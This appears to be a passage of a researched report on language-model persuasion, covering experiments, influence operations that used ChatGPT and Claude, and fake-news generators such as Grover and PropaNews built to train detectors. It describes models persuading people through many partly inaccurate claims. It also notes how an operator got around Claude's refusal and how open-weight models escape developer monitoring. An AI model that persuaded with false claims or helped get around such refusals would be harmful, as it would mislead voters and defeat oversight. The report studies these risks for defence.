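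Promotion had much less effect on posting. The share of people who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after conversations with Grok, both just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It rose by about 4 points with Gemini, which could easily be chance, and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post.

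This advantage for the truth can exist even when average belief shifts equally in both directions, because the same average shift can lead to different behaviour. Suppose ten residents of Eastmere rate a rumour about double-counted ballots at 50, and post about it only if their rating is above 80 or below 20. A model promoting the rumour raises all ten ratings by 12 points, to 62, and nobody posts. A model debunking it lowers three ratings by 40 points, to 10, and leaves the other seven at 50. The average shift is also 12 points, but three people now post that the rumour is false.

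Large shifts of this kind can explain only part of the result, because debunking also had the advantage among participants whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public than in private, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who half believes a rumour can avoid that risk by saying nothing.

Participants in the experiment didn't actually post anything, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Readers' caution about posting limits how far a falsehood spreads from person to person, but it doesn't limit how often an operation can repeat the falsehood through its own fake accounts.

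### Why more claims persuade more

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 help explain these results. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group.

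Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation shifted it 52% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The figures for single messages are closer to the effect a fake article or post might have, although survey participants read more attentively than people scrolling through a feed.

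Earlier work found less benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments were much larger and could detect smaller differences. The two studies nearly agree on tailoring, since giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments.

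Facts, or statements that looked like facts, mattered more. Models told to supply information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% without instructions to use information and 62% with them.

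Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Training for persuasion also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a GPT-4o version from August 2024, so an operator wouldn't need a large commercial model.

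The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models persuade. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. That test was weak, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but other results agree with it. With the total number of claims held constant, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less.

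Even if false claims have no special power to persuade, the subject is a likely reason the accuracy rule weakened promotion so much. The model made about 12 or 13 relevant, checkable claims per conversation with or without the rule, so a shortage of claims doesn't explain the drop. On taxes or immigration, a model can find strong, accurate arguments for either side. For a theory that is simply false, the most convincing evidence usually has to be invented, and the accuracy rule removes it. The rule should therefore help most against false factual claims, such as a stolen election, and least against one-sided arguments about policy.

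People are not good at filtering out false claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and whether participants felt that the other side had lied. The study matched models against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared the topics in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more than that. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

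More information doesn't make every model more persuasive, though. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same information instructions as the *Science* experiments and found that they reduced the share of people GPT-4.1 won over from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Candidates in a real election

Opinions about a well-known candidate are harder to move than opinions about a policy. Lin and colleagues tested this in the other December 2025 study (described in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, *Nature*). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model had instructions to stay polite and factual and to adapt its arguments to each participant's political preferences.

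Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The model moved opponents of its candidate more than supporters, and it was more persuasive when it discussed policies than personality. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, the shift was more than 10 points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

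Most of the claims checked were accurate. But in every country, and whichever model was used, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be uneven. Telling a model to be factual therefore doesn't guarantee that voters on both sides get equally reliable information.

Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on this scale still prefers the other candidate, so a shift of 2 to 3 points does not mean that 2 to 3% of voters change sides. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, and their number depends on the election. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that is a different measure and hard to compare directly with a shift on this scale.

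### From a paid survey to an election

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments had agreed to talk to an AI that they knew would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A campaign or an influence operation first has to get people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how difficult that is by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a political chatbot. One version offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

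They then estimated the cost of persuading one voter as

cost per contact / (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

In the survey, the chatbot and a persuasive video each had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. Chen and colleagues calculated a cost of $100 per persuaded voter for video advertisements and $48 to $74 for the chatbot, assuming that 1% of the video's effect and all of the chatbot's would survive in real life. The 1% was the lowest guess from a group of academics and campaign professionals, whose median guess was 14%. A video advertisement costs about $0.05 per view, and a conversation with the chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68.

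The chatbot's lower cost depends entirely on these assumptions. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the same share of both effects survives, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement, whatever that share is. A person who chooses to talk with a chatbot may well take more from the conversation than someone waiting for an advertisement to end takes from the advertisement, but the difference would have to be very large to make the chatbot cheaper. Recruitment costs would also change if an operator could reach people in a chatbot they already use.

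Those surveys used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as real campaign material. Newer models are more persuasive. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, conversations raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But better arguments can persuade only people who start a conversation, and the advertising test suggests that few will.

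The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with human persuaders 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could still matter, and so could repeated conversations, which the researchers did not test.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the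 best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. With only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. An operation might therefore gain more by getting sympathisers to vote, or by discouraging opponents from voting, than by changing minds. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants did it straight after the conversation, whereas people may vote weeks later, after seeing many competing messages. None of these experiments recorded whether people voted or for whom.

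They also leave out false voting details, which need no long argument and only have to seem true until the polls close.

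## How have real influence operations used language models, and with what effect?

Influence operations have used language models to write comments, rewrite news articles, polish writing attributed to invented journalists and draft reports for the operators' managers. Most of the operations that AI developers have exposed reached few real people. Those that spread furthest did so through news outlets, radio and politicians rather than fake accounts. Several of the best-documented cases from 2026 had little to do with elections, and the companies that investigate these operations measure how many people they reach, not how they affect votes.

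### Invented reporters and a false education office

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how an operation in Iran used seven fictitious authors to place almost 100 articles in online publications around the world. One of them, a supposed freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran in an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the scheme and made it public on October 8, 2026, in its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

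The operators wrote their instructions in Persian and used VPNs to hide their location. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), they used ChatGPT to check and revise the articles and to write the covering letters to editors at small and medium-sized outlets. They also opened social media accounts for the authors, most of whom were supposedly from the United States. One author's name, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

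NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes where some of the almost 100 pieces were placed. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors and later took down their pages. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, hosted posts by Hoskins in a community section where anyone can publish without review. The total therefore includes both articles that an editor accepted and posts that no editor saw. Most of the pieces were about the war, and a smaller number were about American politics. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm with a paying client, but could not identify the firm.

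Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using the model made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with that a few years earlier.

The same OpenAI report covers a Russian operation in Latin America whose staff used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Only a minority of their requests were for fake material. The reports described a research centre that the operators apparently ran through a fake persona called Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's local employees seem not to have known that they worked for Russians. Much of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

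The operators wrote that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

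OpenAI rated this operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far, because a political figure had responded in public. The Brookings Institution's scale runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. It measures how far a story travelled, not how much a model contributed. The trick in Peru needed a false identity and some willing schools, and someone could have done it without a language model. The operators' reports are also unreliable, since OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had not caused.

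### A false think tank and two Chinese campaigns

The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It published an index of national sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) traced the institute's promotion on social media to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

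ChatGPT wrote posts that linked to the institute's website, replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, and German-language posts attacking Ukraine and the German government. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles, which ChatGPT did not write, and found that the operation had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author. An article on migration, for instance, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

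The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. But the website's text, which had not gone through OpenAI's models, referred to Germany's former governing parties as "the Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Fluent model text can hide an operator's origins only in the parts of the operation that use it. Using the model also exposed the rest of this operation, because OpenAI started with the generated social media posts and found the institute through them.

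The posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which covers operations that are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching a real audience. The posts focused on Russia's standing and Western governments, not a particular vote.

Two campaigns from China had even less success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They linked their comments to genuine news reports about power prices, so they mainly deceived readers about who was speaking. The other campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy.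 OpenAI found almost no engagement with either campaign and rated the activity Category One. Neither campaign concerned an election, and OpenAI was reporting on criticism of its own industry.

### Operations aimed at elections

Iranian operators did target the 2024 elections. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes accounts that generated long articles for five websites, and short comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X, about politics in the United States and Britain. More recent election cases come from Anthropic, whose September 2026 report on misuse includes three:

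| Country | Who ran the operation | What the model did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova | Turned local news, polls and opposition posts into articles for Russian state media | About 2,000 views for the one exact match; other Russian outlets carried similar versions |
| Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul that sold access to its platform | Built tools to target voters in all 222 constituencies and to run about 1,000 fake X accounts | Category Two |
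| Kenya | One unidentified person, who also advertised shops | Wrote posts in batches of 50 that praised a minister and attacked the opposition | Category One |

The Moldovan operator spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Sandu's party won, but the claims may still have cost it votes. Kenya doesn't vote until 2027. In Malaysia, the company's software recorded millions of views for one official's account, but it could also generate fake views, and one request was for a million fake views in support of the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the figures.

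In the nine influence cases Anthropic reported, content reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed it. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to write material for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The station broadcast the material daily, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

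OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, reports that some generated social media posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. If one model wrote the whole batch, the difference probably depended more on who posted them and on luck than on the quality of the writing.

The ratings are rough. Anthropic rated a Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI had put a Russian operation in the same category, largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations. When it re-examined the operation a year later (OpenAI, 2025), one of the operation's brands had 172 followers on X, and no post there had more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone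 had reshared them or that news media had cited them.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

Researchers could compare the Russian-backed site DC Weekly before and after it switched to a language model, because they could still recover everything it had published. Threat reports don't allow this comparison, so they can't show how an operation would have done without AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023 in *Generative propaganda*. They collected the site's posts after identifying the operation but before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023.

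Until September 20, 2023, DC Weekly copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. An article from the first day of the change included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Stray notes from the model in other articles showed that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO and a slant towards Donald Trump and the Republicans. They also had the model score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

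The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before it, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also found a statistically significant jump in output using a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a trend on each side of a cut-off date and tests for a gap between them.

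It is less clear that the model caused it. The site had previously copied its text, which takes almost no writing time, so the model cannot have saved much work there. It may have saved time on choosing stories, or the operators may have hired staff or automated other steps in the same month. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes.

**Range.** The team used a statistical method that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what share of an article belongs to each. If pᵢ is the share of topic i, the article's entropy is

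H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article on a single topic scores zero, and one that spreads evenly over many topics scores high. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and it rose for every number of topics the team tried. The average measures the mix of topics within a typical article rather than the variety across the site, so a site with one single-topic article on each of 28 subjects would score zero.

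Wack and colleagues also had a classifier score each article on how well certain descriptions fitted it, from 0 to 1. This gives more direct evidence that the site's subjects changed:

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The Hamas attack on Israel on October 7 could explain part of the shift, but coverage of guns and crime still rose when Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The site had also changed its sources, and the researchers suggest that AI made this possible because the operators could now give a neutral or Russian story the slant they wanted. The researchers can't tell whether the operators chose the new mix of subjects or whether it was a side effect.

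To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a survey experiment using ten randomly selected articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They showed the articles to a sample of American adults balanced by age, gender and party, and analysed 880 responses. After reading an article, participants rated how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

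Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale rescaled to 0–1 (p = 0.513). The older articles were mostly written by people at partisan outlets, so the model roughly matched text that people had written to persuade. With only 20 articles on one subject, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't measure how many real visitors read the site or believed it.

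DC Weekly's greatest success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine when it published carefully crafted inventions of this kind. If so, counting readers of the machine-written articles would miss much of their value to the operation. After the site was exposed, its operators quickly set up several similar ones.

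### What open-weight models change

OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate these operators because the operators typed their plans into services the companies run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that an earlier Chinese operation posted short comments on X and placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that his team could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

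Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on private computers, and they have no accounts to ban. In the Central African case, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. Someone with a downloaded model can get around such a refusal more easily, by retraining the model or trying another one.

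Even on hosted services, a ban often only delays an operation. The Iranian group that wrote about the 2024 elections came back, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes its new round of comments on American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Companies can help one another when an operator moves between them. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a returning user. This cooperation stops working when the operator runs a model on a private machine.

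Some operators have probably already moved away from hosted services. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for covert online operations favours running Chinese open-weight models locally, and the company does not know why the people in its June cases used ChatGPT instead. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators and those who prefer American services.

Investigators can still use evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's Central African investigation began with a tip from a group that tracks Wagner, and near-identical articles published within three minutes of one another exposed the French agency's sites.

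### The argument that effects have been small

Many researchers think people have overestimated the danger to elections. The Alan Turing Institute's reviews of the 2024 elections found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed a result. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reached a similar view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro has also argued that the effects have been small.

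Their main reason is that cheaper text does not bring an audience. The threat reports mostly support this, since thousands of articles on unknown websites attracted almost no readers. A false post also competes for attention with news, advertisements, candidates and friends. Readers who wanted false stories about a politician they disliked could already find plenty before 2022. Finally, most people's votes follow long-standing party loyalties. Even the conversations in Lin and colleagues' experiments moved support for a presidential candidate only slightly.

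These are good reasons to doubt that machine-written text has swung a national election, but they apply less well to small contests. Suppose a false polling date reaches 2,000 voters in Eastmere and keeps 1% of them at home. Those 20 lost votes would be too few to notice in a national result but could decide a council seat with a margin of a dozen. Party loyalty offers little protection against a false date, and local contests attract fewer reporters who might correct it.

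Lower costs may matter most for people who could not run an operation before. Working alone, the Bangladeshi operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. The Malaysian platform offered customers targeting, fake accounts and a fake news site in one package. More people can now afford to attempt such operations, though most attempts may fail.

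Operations can also partly solve the distribution problem by publishing through outlets that already have an audience. OpenAI compared the campaigns in its October report and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. Fluent writing matters more here than on social media, because an editor has to accept the article. Still, the Iranian articles went mainly to small outlets, and nobody has shown that they changed readers' opinions.

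The United States also entered the 2026 midterms with less federal coordination against foreign interference. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA cut back its election work that year. These changes left local officials more dependent on companies and volunteers for warnings. Harm is now more likely to go unnoticed, but the changes aren't evidence that harm occurred.

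A month before the midterms, DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. The vote on November 3 has not settled that question. OpenAI had exposed the invented reporters less than four weeks before the vote, but their main subject was the war. The false video about Senate candidate James Talarico was a more direct attempt to affect a race, but measuring its effect would require data on who saw it and how they voted.

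### Why a lack of detected harm is weak evidence

A failure to find evidence that disinformation affected an election is more reassuring if investigators were likely to notice such an effect. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that disinformation decided a race, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9% if investigators would notice such an effect 90% of the time, but only to 44% if they would notice it 20% of the time. A large national swing is closer to the 90% case, and a false polling date in a private neighbourhood group is closer to the 20% case.

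The Alan Turing Institute attributed its own finding for the United States mainly to a lack of data on how voters had responded. Developers' reports have a different bias. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still preparing and loses sight of the content once it is live, so low engagement in its cases partly reflects early detection. Successful operations that used another model, or that nobody noticed, are missing from the record.

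To measure real effects, researchers would need to know who saw the content, and only platforms have that information. Researchers would also need a similar comparison group that did not see it, because people who follow conspiracy accounts already differ from other voters. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to combine them with surveys or local results.

The study would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ in turnout, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

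n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

people, where p is the normal turnout. With turnout at 50%, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people in each group. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a point takes about 3.9 million, far more than the electorate of any town where so small a drop might decide the result. Researchers could pool many local races, but only if they knew which ones an operation had targeted.

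Researchers can't ethically show real voters a false polling date to see who stays at home. They could instead use a chance event, such as a ban on a network in the middle of early voting, and compare places where the network's posts had spread with similar places where they had not. To isolate what the language model added, they would also need to compare the same operation's results with and without it. Wack and colleagues came close to making that comparison for production and persuasiveness, but they had no data on the real readers of the site they studied.

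## Why do researchers build fake-news generators to train detectors?

A detector needs examples to learn from, but a new influence operation provides very few. Defenders usually get its articles only after a platform has blocked the accounts behind them, and by then the operators may have opened new ones. Many researchers therefore build a program that writes false articles and train a detector on its output. This works best when the synthetic articles resemble those a real operation publishes; otherwise, the detector may learn to recognize one language model's style but learn little that helps it identify disinformation.

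Real examples of fake news are slow to collect. Untrustworthy websites also publish true stories, so someone has to check every claim before labelling an article false. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022) notes that many false articles disappear soon after they go online. Fact-checkers' archives are more reliable, but small. Examples also go out of date, and *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) recommends generating new ones that reflect current narratives.

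### Grover

The approach goes back to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), which describes fake news as a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary writes false stories that are persuasive or likely to spread, and that look real to readers and the verifier. The verifier has to tell real stories from fake ones, with unlimited real news to learn from but few stories by this adversary. Zellers and colleagues expected each side to keep improving in response to the other, so they built a strong adversary before real adversaries of this kind became common.

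Their generator, Grover, treats a news article as five connected parts and models their joint distribution:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The model assigns a probability to every combination of website, date, authors, headline and text. A user can therefore supply some of these parts and have the model write the others, such as an article to fit a headline or a better headline to fit an article.

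Language models write in one direction, so a simple version of Grover could fill in an article's five parts only in a fixed order. Training it on every possible order would mean covering 120 cases. Zellers and colleagues instead split each training article's parts at random into two groups and had Grover predict one group and then the other, in a standard order within each group. This reduces the number of cases to 32 and still lets Grover write any missing part.

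Grover learned from 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Training the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $25,000, which real adversaries could easily afford.

To test how convincing Grover's articles were, Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 articles from each of four groups: mainstream news, articles from propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of both. The propaganda's average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote it, while Grover's versions of mainstream news scored lower than the originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the increase mostly reflects a better imitation of news style and doesn't show that more people would believe the claims.

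### The detection test

Zellers and colleagues then turned Grover into a detector. They trained it and several other models on 5,000 machine-written and 5,000 human-written articles, and tested them on 8,000 more. According to their summary, Grover reached 92% accuracy and the best other detectors reached 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of this gap comes from size. These are the detailed results against the largest Grover generator:

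| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest version | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle version | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

GPT-2 is an early OpenAI text generator, and BERT is a Google model for analysing text. Neither was tested at Grover's full size. Among models of about equal size, Grover led by 9 points rather than 19 or more. The generator and the largest detector were also snapshots of the same training run, and a defender will rarely have a model so closely related to an adversary's.

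Zellers and colleagues also tested a case closer to the one defenders usually face. They assumed they had only a few articles from the largest Grover model and filled the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller version. With 16 to 256 articles from the largest model, the detector was about 78% accurate. Without the smaller model's articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. This is some of the best evidence that synthetic training data helps, although the smaller model was again closely related to the largest one.

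### Why a generator can recognise its own traces

During training, Grover always predicted the next word of human-written text. When it generates an article, it continues its own text instead, so one odd phrase makes another more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover's freely generated text drifted further from human language as an article went on.

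Developers can limit the drift by preventing a model from choosing very unlikely words. In nucleus sampling, the model chooses only among the most probable words, whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. But people do use unlikely words now and then. If each word a person writes has a probability p of falling within that group, the probability that all n words of a text do so is

pⁿ

With p = 0.96, the chance that a text contains no unlikely words is about 20% for a 40-word post and about one in 700 million for a 500-word article. The absence of unlikely words is therefore strong evidence about a long article but weak evidence about a short post.

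To use this evidence, a detector has to estimate which words the generator would have excluded, and a near-copy of the generator does that best. Zellers and colleagues think this explains why BERT, which models language differently, did worse.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) concluded that the best models for generating fake news are also the best at detecting it. Later work mostly contradicts this as a general rule. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published later that year, reported that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that isn't designed to write text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a given word, while GPT-2 uses only those before it.

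A detector built from one generator does not necessarily work on text from others. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) cites tests in which the ready-made Grover detector did poorly on text from other models, but much better on whole articles by GPT-2, which has the same architecture as Grover.

In the largest recent test, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote 1,000 texts, then judged all of these and 1,000 by people. No model did best on its own writing. Four models were significantly better at recognising their own texts than those by other models of the same generation, and three were significantly worse. Newer models were generally better detectors, whichever model had written the text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to identify which of ten models had written a text did little better than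 chance.

These models answered questions without special training, whereas Zellers and colleagues had trained Grover on thousands of labelled articles, so the results don't contradict Grover's score. They suggest that the score came from retraining a model closely related to the generator, and that language models have no general ability to recognise their own output.

### Machine-written is not the same as false

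Grover's test measured only authorship detection. Nobody checked whether the machine's articles were false, so the test left veracity detection open.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether the same detector could identify machine-written text and whether it could tell true machine-written text from false. They added a single machine-written sentence to human-written articles and retrained the detector on examples, after which it spotted the altered articles with 95% accuracy. They then had Grover answer questions about CNN stories, sorted the answers into true and false by hand, and trained the detector to separate them. It reached only 71% accuracy, partly because the false answers tended to be longer. On short false answers, its accuracy was 62%.

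Small edits were even harder to detect. When the researchers reversed the meaning of two statements in a *New York Times* article, the detector was right 53% of the time. A language model writes true and false sentences in much the same style, so style is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. Checking other sources helped. A volunteer who judged Grover's answers without them had an F1 score of 0.68, and another who could consult them had 0.84, though the comparison involved only these two people.

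### PropaNews and disinformation written by people

Huang and McKeown wanted synthetic articles that would help detect falsehoods written by people. They first read about 40 false articles from untrustworthy sites. About a third used propaganda techniques. More than 55% mixed false information with true, usually with only one or two false claims, whereas Grover invents the whole text of its articles.

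Their program therefore starts from a real report from an outlet such as *The Guardian*. It picks the most important sentence and has a language model write a replacement. Another model checks whether the new sentence follows from the old one. If it does, the new sentence is probably still true, so the program discards it.

In 30% of the false articles, the program also adds an invented statement by an expert or official, a technique known as appeal to authority. In another 30%, it adds emotive words such as "deadly", known as loaded language. The remaining 40% contain only the false sentence.

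About 400 crowd workers then searched trustworthy news sites for evidence, and Huang and McKeown kept only the articles whose new sentence the workers marked inaccurate. Workers were instructed to choose "inaccurate" if they found no support for the sentence, so some of these sentences may be unverifiable rather than false. The finished dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine.

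Huang and McKeown published the articles but not the generator. They trained two detectors on different datasets and tested both on real-world articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had examined. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random false article as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | RoBERTa, PolitiFact | RoBERTa, Snopes | Grover, PolitiFact | Grover, Snopes |
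|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written by Grover | 57.7% | 48.4% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| PropaNews method, no human check | 60.4% | 51.5% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| PropaNews, no propaganda techniques | 61.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| PropaNews | 65.3% | 53.0% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

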